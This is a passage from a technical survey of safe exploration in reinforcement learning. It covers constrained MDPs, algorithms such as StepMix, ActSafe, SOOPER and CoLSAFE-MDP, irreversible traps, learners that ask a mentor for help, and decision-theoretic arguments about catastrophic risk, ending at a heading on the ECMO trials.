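The rules above compare the learner's reward with a baseline's. A constrained Markov decision process instead measures safety separately from reward, by giving every action in every state a cost, such as 1 for each collision. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. During learning, this limit can apply to the average over all episodes, to most episodes or to every episode.

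Suppose the limit is 10 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 4 and 16. Its average cost is exactly 10, so the differences from the limit add up to zero even though every second episode is unsafe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) describe this as error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. If only the excesses are counted, each of the 500 unsafe episodes in a run of 1,000 adds 6, for a total of 3,000.

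Common methods do swing back and forth like this. They subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward, raising the weight after an unsafe episode and lowering it after a safe one, so the policy overshoots in both directions. Müller and colleagues dampen the swings by adding a bonus for varied actions and a term that keeps the weight down. In simulations with five states and five actions, the usual method kept breaking the safety limit, while theirs settled on a safe policy.

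They prove that the sum of the excesses over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93. The share of episodes that break the limit by more than any fixed amount therefore shrinks to zero, but halving the bound on that share takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. Their simulated learner did better than the bound, with settings they chose by experiment.

Müller and colleagues also explain why their method can't be safe in every episode. A learner that starts with no information about the costs can't identify an unsafe action without trying it. Methods that guarantee safety in every episode therefore start from something already known to be safe, as SafeOpt does.

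Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, assume such a baseline policy and require every episode's expected reward to be at least γ. High reward in one episode can't make up for low reward in another, so their method, StepMix, combines caution and exploration within each episode. It follows the baseline for the first few steps and an optimistic policy for the rest, using the fewest baseline steps that keep the lower bound on expected reward at or above γ.

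Suppose γ is 2.3, and the lower limit is 2.6 with two baseline steps and 2.0 with one. The learner follows the baseline throughout the first of the two steps, but only half the time in the second, when it otherwise follows the optimistic policy. This brings the lower limit down to 2.3. As the learner's estimates improve, the lower limits rise until it no longer needs baseline steps.

Cautious exploration again adds a term to the regret bound. The term depends on 1/κ², where κ is the amount by which the baseline's expected reward exceeds γ, and it grows with the number of episodes only through logarithms. In the guarantees of two earlier methods for general constraints, OptPess-LP and DOPE, 1/κ multiplies the whole regret. Li and colleagues compared both methods with StepMix on a simulated problem with four states and two actions. OptPess-LP never left the baseline policy, so its regret grew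 linearly, although its guaranteed regret is sublinear. DOPE began to explore before StepMix but had much higher regret.

### ActSafe: explore first, then earn

The methods above keep a table of states and actions, which is impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for such problems, ActSafe, which learns a model that predicts how each action changes the state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It treats a policy as safe if the policy's expected cost stays within the limit under the worst model that fits the data.

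For a set number of episodes, the learner ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy it expects to visit the situations it knows least about. This reduces its uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is nearly as good as the best policy that can be reached safely. It requires at least one safe policy at the start, a limit on how abruptly the dynamics and costs can change, and random disturbances of a known size. The number of exploratory episodes required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

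In simulations, the learner explored for ten episodes and then had to swing up a pendulum. ActSafe had no safety violations during exploration. A version of ActSafe that relied on its average model and an earlier method with no safety rule broke the safety limit, but both ended with higher rewards than ActSafe, which was still ruling out some policies because of its remaining uncertainty.

### SOOPER: hand over to a safe policy

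ActSafe's guarantee covers the final policy, so the learner can earn very little while it explores. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also limits the reward lost during learning. It starts from a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or old data.

At every step, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking its chosen action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it switches to the cautious policy instead of taking the action. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. The learner may take the action if the pessimistic estimate is 5, but not if it is 7.

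The learner uses its model of the environment to plan its next policy. A planned run ends when the learner would have to hand control to the cautious policy, and the run then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. Planning therefore favours policies that avoid a handover when doing so yields more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes the learner explore while it works on the task, so it needs no separate exploration phase.

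Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected cost stays within the limit with high probability, and that regret over N episodes is on the order of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the learner can still find out about the dynamics. Regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which requires very smooth dynamics.

The cautious policy must also meet the demanding condition that, from every state, its future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The learner can then safely switch to the cautious policy from any state the best policy reaches, and once its model is accurate enough, it has little need to interrupt the best policy. GoSafe's guarantee depends on a similar condition.

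In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without touching them. SOOPER started with a cautious policy from a simulator and continued training on the real car. In five runs, it ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those in the simulator, it stayed within the limit every time and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

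### CoLSAFE-MDP: safe at every step

A limit on expected cost still allows some runs to end in a collision. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, require that, with high probability, every state the learner visits is safe. Their example is a Mars rover that does not know which ground is safe or where the interesting rocks are.

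Their method, CoLSAFE-MDP, divides the terrain into a finite number of places. It assumes a known safe starting area, a known destination for each move, and a known limit L on how fast safety and reward change with distance. SafeOpt makes similar assumptions, but it can try any action it has certified as safe, while a rover has to drive to each place. The rover therefore enters a new place only if it can certify the place as safe, reach it through certified places and get back.

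The rover first drives to the places at the edge of the certified area where its safety estimates are least certain, and takes measurements there. Once its uncertainty is low enough throughout the area, it looks for the best policy within that area. Murali and colleagues prove that the rover stays safe and reaches a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

SafeOpt's Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulates, because doubling the measurements multiplies the computation by about eight. CoLSAFE-MDP instead estimates the safety of a place from a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. Each new measurement changes only the estimates nearby, so the work per measurement does not grow. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe places as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety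 violation.

Averaging can't reduce the uncertainty below Lλ, because the measured places differ slightly from the one the rover is assessing. If safety changes by up to 0.1 per metre and the rover averages over 2 metres, it may never certify ground that exceeds the safety threshold by less than 0.2. A smaller λ lowers this limit but leaves fewer measurements to average.

### Where deep-learning methods still lose reward

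Methods that work with camera images and large neural networks usually give up part of the guarantee. ActSafe's version for images measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. It also needs 200,000 practice steps in which violations don't count, because an untrained network can't yet predict what is safe. On standard simulated driving tasks, this version broke the limit far less than earlier methods but earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. As and colleagues suggest that the caution needed for safety may explain the gap.

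Other methods train a network, called a safety critic, to predict which actions will lead to harm, or use a filter that replaces each unsafe action with a safe one before the learner takes it. As and colleagues note that filters are easy to add to any learner but can make its exploration arbitrarily bad, because they prevent harm without directing the learner to useful information. Wendl and colleagues similarly criticize many methods that work at large scale, including some with safety critics, for often neglecting how to collect informative data.

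Experiments with ActSafe support this criticism. In three tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal, a learner that pursued reward alone within the safety limit did much worse than ActSafe, which explored first. In another task with rare rewards, a learner that began with random actions, without regard for safety, also did worse than ActSafe, which directs its exploration.

A cost limit of zero creates a different problem. Costs are never negative, so the sum that SOOPER checks at each step can never be below zero. The learner would hand over to the cautious policy at every step and never improve on it, even if a better policy with no cost existed. StepMix has a similar difficulty when its baseline policy only just meets the required reward, because the added term in its regret bound goes to infinity as κ approaches zero.

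## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

The cautious learners in the last section could risk experimenting because they could go back to a baseline or a known safe policy. A trap removes that option. It is a situation from which no later action can recover the reward that was possible before, such as a crashed helicopter or a dead patient.

Most guarantees for learners assume there are no traps. In the Markov decision processes of Jaksch and colleagues, the learner can get from every state to every other. Azar and colleagues let the problem restart after a fixed number of steps, so a mistake can spoil only one attempt. In an ordinary bandit problem, every action stays available and rewards are bounded, so one trial can lose only a limited amount of reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out a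 less obvious way of avoiding the problem, which is to define regret by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. A learner that has crashed then counts as successful, because nothing it could do now would help.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers present reachability, the assumption that a learner can get from any state to any other, as a harmless technicality. They argue that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them properly. People take care not to rely on this assumption when, for example, they avoid skiing down a slope into a valley without a lift.

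### Two doors

Suppose a learner is in a hallway where it receives a reward of 0.5 every round. Two unmarked doors lead to rooms that it can never leave once it enters. One room gives a reward of 1 every round, and the other gives 0. The good room is on the left in world 1 and on the right in world 2.

A round in the hallway loses 0.5 in either world. A round behind a door loses 1 in one world and nothing in the other. Either way, the losses in the two worlds add up to 1. The hallway gives no information about the doors, so the learner behaves the same way in both worlds until it goes through one, and then it can't change course. Over T rounds,

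$$R_1(T) + R_2(T) = T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max\{R_1(T), R_2(T)\} \ge \frac{T}{2}$$

Regret therefore grows linearly in at least one world, even if the learner chooses at random. An optimistic learner such as R-max walks through a door at once and loses all the possible reward in one of the worlds. A learner that acts only when it is certain an action is safe stays in the hallway and loses half the possible reward in both. More time does not help, because the learner can get useful information only by taking an irreversible action.

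*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if traps are possible and the learner has no other source of knowledge. The learner needs some way to tell the doors apart before it opens one.

### Going only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel propose that a learner should explore only where it can probably get back. Suppose someone recalls the learner at a random moment τ, with the same small probability at every step. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe for a home state s₀ if there is a return policy π_r such that

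$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_\tau,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\right] \ge \delta$$

Here β stands for the learner's beliefs about the environment, P for the unknown transition probabilities and S_τ for the learner's state when it is recalled. B is 1 if the learner reaches home and 0 if it doesn't. With δ = 0.98, a learner flying a model helicopter could land it safely with 98% probability whenever someone ended the experiment.

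The learner must have one return policy that works often enough across all the environments it considers possible. Suppose the way home is either uphill or to the left, with equal probability, and a wrong turn is fatal. A successful return policy exists in each case, but the learner doesn't know which one to use, so its chance of getting home is 50%.

Averaging over the possibilities is also misleading. Suppose a hatch either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In an averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening it, so a learner that keeps trying is sure to get out. In reality, the learner has only a 50% chance of ever getting out.

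Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy at least one of the three conditions in every clause on a list. On the map, the way home has one stage per clause, and each stage has three passages, one per condition. A passage is open only if its condition holds. The learner treats all values as equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for safety would therefore also solve such puzzles quickly.

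They therefore use a stricter constraint that is easier to check. Their method plans in the averaged environment, but subtracts a penalty at each step for uncertainty about where action a in state s leads:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[\min\left(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-\mathbb{E}_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right]$$

This makes the estimated probability of return a lower bound on the true probability. The learner first finds the return policy with the highest bound, then looks for the most promising exploration policy that satisfies the constraint. Both steps are standard planning problems.

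The bound can be loose. In one of the paper's examples, the way back crosses an unseen square that blocks the learner at one of its five possible heights, so the true probability of return is 80%. In the averaged environment, each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8 and has a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The learner expects to need 1.25 attempts, so the bound is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 60%. A learner that requires a 70% chance of return (δ = 0.7) would refuse this trip, even though the true chance is 80%.

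Still, the constraint can make exploration more productive. In a simulation based on terrain data from Mars, a rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much 15,000 steps reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

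The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater. With a requirement of 100%, it could not explore at all.

Besides giving up some trips that it wrongly judges unsafe, the method rules out every one-way move, including moves to somewhere better. Even if a sign marked the good door in the hallway, the learner would stay where it is, because it could not come back. The allowed risk can also add up, because the learner plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home. Ten steps that each use the full 2% allowance leave only an 82% chance of getting all the way back.

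### Why trying everything is fatal

If one action is fatal, some exploration schedules that ensure learning also ensure that the learner is eventually destroyed. Suppose one of ten actions destroys the learner, and that action never looks best, so the learner picks it only when choosing at random. If the learner chooses at random in round t with probability 1/t, which is often enough to find the best action in a bandit problem, its chance of surviving is 47% after 1,000 rounds and 24% after a million, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. With probability 1/t², the learner has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it explores too rarely to be sure of finding the best action.

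Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about learners that could face any environment a computer program could simulate. It uses two standards that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V^π be the expected discounted reward from following policy π after everything that has happened so far, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever, and let V* be the highest value still possible. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

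$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where h_t is the history up to step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this difference over time goes to zero, so it may still make serious mistakes in a shrinking share of steps.

Both standards do not penalize a learner for falling into a trap, because they compare it only with the best result still possible. Lattimore and Hutter note that a learner that led itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. In the two-door example, a learner behind the wrong door meets the strong standard from then on, although its regret grows linearly.

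Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy without random choices can meet the strong standard in every computable environment, for any computable discount function. Suppose "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. To meet the standard here, a learner without random choices must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row. But then it would miss the best policy in an environment that looks identical until a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. A learner that chooses randomly can explore less and less often and still never stop trying such runs. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this to construct Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded, so the 2020 theorem is about learners that exist, at least in theory.

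The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings the value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "no heaven". Without it, a learner could find such a heaven and have no reason to explore further.

The main step is a lemma named "try everything". If a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will respond to it infinitely many times by following any given policy that a program could carry out, for any given number of steps.

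The proof for a single action works by contradiction. Suppose the learner jumps off a ledge exactly n times, although it keeps coming back to the ledge. An imaginary second environment matches the real one until the (n + 1)th jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so the learner must be asymptotically optimal there too. Since it never makes that jump, it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both environments. In the imaginary one, a value of 1 is available every time it reaches the ledge, but its own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because the real environment has no heaven. The difference therefore never goes to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the learner is strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer sequences by adding one step at a time.

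An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. By the lemma, the learner keeps carrying out that policy. The probability that the event still has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. For ε = 0.01, it is below 1% after 500 attempts. So for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible.

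If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner either destroys itself or eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer harm itself at all must have lost much of its ability to act. For weakly optimal learners, the theorem covers only opportunities that keep arising in a positive share of all steps, so a danger that arises ever more rarely could leave such a learner unharmed.

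### What the theorem means for real agents

The lemma requires the learner to account for every environment that a program could simulate, including one in which the thousandth jump off a ledge leads to paradise. A learner that rules out such environments in advance can stop after a few bad results. The Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring considers them possible but too unlikely to be worth testing, so it is not asymptotically optimal and the theorem does not apply to it.

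The result also describes only the infinite limit, so it doesn't estimate when the disaster will happen, and a learner could work well for a thousand years first. Incapacitation is also not always bad. A learner that could permanently fence off a cliff would make the fall inaccessible and lose little. Desirable events, too, either happen or become inaccessible. Destruction is the most alarming case of the theorem, which is more generally about how thoroughly the learner explores.

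Cohen and colleagues argue that generality makes the result more relevant, because the real world is not a small Markov decision process whose states keep recurring. They compare the learner to a child whose parents keep its surroundings safe enough that it may break an arm but not its neck. Designers can likewise train a learner where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after deployment.

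The theorem is strongest as an objection to the goal of eventual optimality in every possible environment, because a learner that meets this goal will try every repeatable way of destroying itself. In practice, designers need to choose a different goal.

### Declining to act

A learner that can safely do nothing can sometimes manage without help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that sees a new case in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in the most familiar case, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases.

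The method follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and only where past results have not shown the policy to be harmful. The region grows with the planned number of rounds, because a longer run can tolerate a larger mistake. If the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, regret is sublinear.

Caution fails if every case is too unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1, there are 1,000 rounds and every case lies 1,000 units from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 each time, so always abstaining could forgo 1,000 in total. But it might also earn −999, so a single trial could lose about as much. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the distance grows with the number of rounds in this way.

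### Asking a mentor

The learner can solve the two-door problem by asking one question of someone who knows the rooms. A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the learner can ask to choose an action, and the aim is for the learner to ask less and less often.

Cohen and colleagues design a learner called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Its value eventually at least matches the mentor's:

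$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_t)-V^{\text{mentor}}(h_t)\right]\ge 0$$

One experiment compared Mentee, a learner that sometimes hands control to a mentor, with three asymptotically optimal learners, including Inq. The test used a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. The three asymptotically optimal learners explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than any of them or the mentor.

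Mentee's guarantee compares its value with the mentor's from the same history, so if Mentee falls into a trap, it only has to do as well as the mentor would from inside the trap. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting, by generalising badly from what it has seen.

### When questions can become rare

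Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look at the chance of disaster itself. In each round, the learner sees a case x_t and either acts or asks. Its payoff μ_t(x_t, a_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which it never observes. The payoffs multiply to give the chance of getting through all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's:

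$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy. Sublinear regret would not be enough here. An extra risk of 1/√T per round shrinks to zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and survival is practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero.

They assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar cases. If the learner uses the mentor's answer for case x′ in case x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the cases. For instance, two spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray would usually call for the same treatment.

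This is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret goes to 1. Their proof divides the possible cases into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and at most 1,000 questions, with L = 1 and cases spread evenly between 0 and 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there and takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds. The average risk each time is 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving all those rounds is about 1 in 80,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

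The learner can succeed if the mentor's answers in some cases help predict the answers in others. Suppose a doctor always operates when a measurement exceeds some threshold, and the learner doesn't know the threshold. Each answer then settles a whole range of cases. Plaut and colleagues require that the learner know the set of policies the mentor might be following, and that this set have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of cases for which the set contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for thresholds but has no limit for the sections in the proof. The cases must also not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can pick them freely, the set must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

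The algorithm gives more weight to policies that agree with the mentor's answers, and follows one of them. It asks for help if the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar case. The weighting makes mistakes rare. Asking for help also keeps each mistake small, because the algorithm acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. As a result, the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero.

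Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions change the state, nothing resets and there may be infinitely many states. The mentor and the learner start in the same state and follow their own paths, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. Unlike Mentee, a learner that enters a trap its mentor would have avoided loses reward in every later round. The proof bounds how far the learner's states can drift from those the mentor would have reached. If the earlier guarantee limits the total extra risk to r, regret over T rounds is at most (T + 1)r. With a total risk of 1% over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most about 100 in reward.

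If n numbers describe each situation, regret and the number of questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. With n = 1, the share of rounds with a question falls to 10% after about 10,000 rounds. With n = 10, it takes about 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe the method as not ready for practical use. It also needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, and building one is itself an open problem.

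### Doing better than the mentor

Matching a mediocre mentor is a modest goal. The learner of Plaut and colleagues learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so it cannot discover that another policy would earn more reward. Mentee observes rewards and can outperform its mentor, as it did on the grid, but it is not guaranteed to.

Kosoy's guarantee goes further because it covers regret relative to the best policy, even if the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, rarely follows that policy. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The actions the advisor might take are therefore all safe and include a best one.

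The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it lets the advisor act and watches. The plausible hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do in these cases, so each observation provides information, which limits how often the learner needs help.

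The learner's horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Total regret grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the number of delegations about doubles and the bound on total regret grows eightfold, so the bound on regret per step halves.

The price is a much narrower setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, one of which must be true. The bound on regret per step is also weak. Apart from a constant, it is

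$$\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)(t+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

where A is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, this takes a horizon of at least 28 million steps, even if the constant is 1.

Suppose an advisor drives to work by a slow road on most days and by a faster, equally safe road on one day in 20. Kosoy's learner can conclude from the rare trips that the fast road is safe, try it and eventually take it every day. But if the advisor never uses the fast road, the learner cannot tell whether the advisor avoids it out of habit or because its bridge is unsafe. The learner will then always take the slow road, even if the bridge is safe.

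## When is a worse final policy worth accepting for the sake of safety?

A worse final policy is usually considered worth accepting when the expected harm of exploring exceeds the expected gain from better later choices. For example, a commuter who never tests a doubtful bridge loses a few minutes every day, but testing it could be fatal.

### Why patience cannot outweigh an irreversible risk

In the earlier example, a known action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried one has a 0.1 probability of giving 0.6 in every round and otherwise always gives nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a harmless trial lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.44 and raises expected later rewards by 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, for a net gain of 0.55.

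Now suppose there is also an overall chance q that the untried action proves bad and ends all later reward. The learner would then lose the 0.5 per round that it could have gone on earning, which is worth 49.5. Trying pays only if

$$0.99 > 0.44 + 49.5\,q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < \frac{0.55}{49.5} \approx 1.1\%$$

For other discount factors, the limit is 0.02 − 0.88(1 − γ)/γ.

| Discount factor | Average length of the game | Highest acceptable q |
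|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 rounds | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 1.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 1.9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 rounds | 1.99% |

The acceptable chance of ending the game never rises above 2%, however patient the learner is. But a recoverable loss of any size can be worth accepting if the game is long enough. If the loss from the trial were 44 instead of 0.44, the trial would be worthwhile in a game that lasts more than about 4,400 rounds on average. With a 3% chance of ending the game, each later round adds an expected gain of 0.01 and an expected loss of 0.015, so a longer game makes the trial worse.

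The ceiling is 2%, which is the expected gain per round (0.01) divided by the reward per round at stake (0.5). It rises with the reward the untried action could give. If that action could give 1 instead of 0.6, the ceiling would be 10%.

### Expected value or a fixed limit

The best argument for always maximising expected value is that it compares the harm of refusing a trial with the harm of running it. Someone who refuses every trial with any risk of disaster also accepts a loss, but never checks how large it is. Maximising expected value also earns a learner the most in the long run when it faces many separate small decisions.

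Maximising expected value is harder to defend when one decision puts everything at stake. Suppose the untried action gave 10 per round with probability 0.1. Never trying it is worth 50, and trying it is worth 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 100, even if every failure ends all later reward. A learner that maximises expected value would therefore accept a 90% chance of ruin. A defender of this approach can reply that the numbers should measure how much each outcome is really worth, and that few outcomes are worth 20 times as much as a decent one. But people would then have to agree on how to value the outcomes, which is often no easier.

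The chance of disaster, q, is also hard to estimate. To be 95% sure that it is below 1.1%, a learner would need about 270 similar trials without a disaster, and it can't safely run them itself. If it estimates q at 0.5% and goes ahead, it expects to gain 0.30, but if q is really 10%, its expected loss is 4.4. If it refuses a harmless trial, it gives up only 0.55.

This asymmetry is the main reason to set a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, such as 0.1%, and to apply it however large the possible gain. The limit has to cover all trials together, because a learner that takes a 0.1% risk a thousand times has only a 37% chance of surviving. In the example, the limit rules out the trial with q = 0.5%, and the learner gives up only 0.30 out of a total of 50.

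A fixed limit on the risk of exploration can make the final policy much worse when the known action is itself dangerous. If a newborn has an 80% chance of dying under the usual treatment, a rule against any new treatment with more than a 0.1% chance of causing death would exclude almost everything that might help.

### Waiting for information

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. They found a reason to delay it that applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

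Suppose a dam is worth 10, while leaving the valley wild is worth 30 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The wild valley is worth 7.5 on average, so a government that must decide today should build. If a survey will show the wild valley's value within a year, and the delay costs 1, waiting is worth 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 14. A government that waited but ignored the survey would build a year late and get 9. The difference between 14 and 9 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information that a delay brings before an irreversible commitment.

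A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If the delay cost 6, the quasi-option value would still be 5, but waiting would be worth only 9, so the government should build at once. *Quasi-option value* (1987) makes this distinction in reply to claims that the value can be negative. The value is always positive, but the net benefit of preservation may not be. Irreversibility also isn't always on the side of development. The OECD notes that investment costs can be irreversible too, as with fishing boats that have no other use.

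The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. They call this independent learning. A learner in a bandit problem, by contrast, can usually find out an action's reward only by trying it.

In the running example, with γ = 0.99, suppose someone else will find out in ten rounds whether the untried action is good and tell the learner. Waiting for the answer is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 1 = 0.90, more than the 0.55 from an immediate trial, even if the trial is harmless. Waiting remains better for delays of up to 59 rounds. If nobody else will find out, waiting is worth nothing, and the learner in the hallway with two unmarked doors could wait forever without learning which one to open.

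### Who bears the risk

These calculations add up rewards as if one learner received them all. If each round affects a different person, the first bears an expected loss of 0.44 and later people get the gain of 0.99. The fairness objection is that a gain to others doesn't justify imposing a loss on someone who gets none of it.

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, require that every person receive at least the expected reward of a known safe action, given everything learned so far. The learner may choose randomly among actions, so a promising action can offset a doubtful one in the expected reward.

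In their example, the safe action has a reward of 0, and four untried actions have expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Trying an action once reveals its fixed reward. The learner can offer the first person a one-third chance of the first action and a two-thirds chance of the third, because the expected reward is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, the same as the safe action's. Once it finds any action with a positive reward, it can use that action to offset the risk of trying all the others. But if it tries the two promising actions on their own and both turn out to be negative, it has nothing left to offset that risk and must stay with the safe action forever, even if the third action is excellent.

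The rule permits exploration only if some untried action looks better than the safe one. In the running example, the untried action has an expected reward of 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the safe one, so no lottery qualifies and no one ever tries it, even if the trial is harmless and would benefit everyone who comes later. A less strict version lets people volunteer or compensates them for the expected loss.

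### Equipoise in medical trials

A third answer is equipoise, a principle from medicine. If nobody knows which of two treatments is better, a patient loses nothing in expectation by receiving one at random.

In *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a lecture on medical ethics, Truog distinguishes two versions of equipoise. Personal equipoise requires each doctor to have no preference, but researchers usually believe in the treatments they study. Clinical equipoise, which Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1987, requires only that the medical community as a whole be uncertain. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients, knowing that a colleague would recommend the other.

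Equipoise weakens as a trial succeeds, because each result makes one treatment look better. The doctor's duty to the next patient then conflicts with the need for evidence that will convince other doctors. This conflict is sharpest when the outcome is death and results come within days, as in the trials of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns whose lungs were failing. ECMO draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back so the lungs can rest.

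### The ECMO trials

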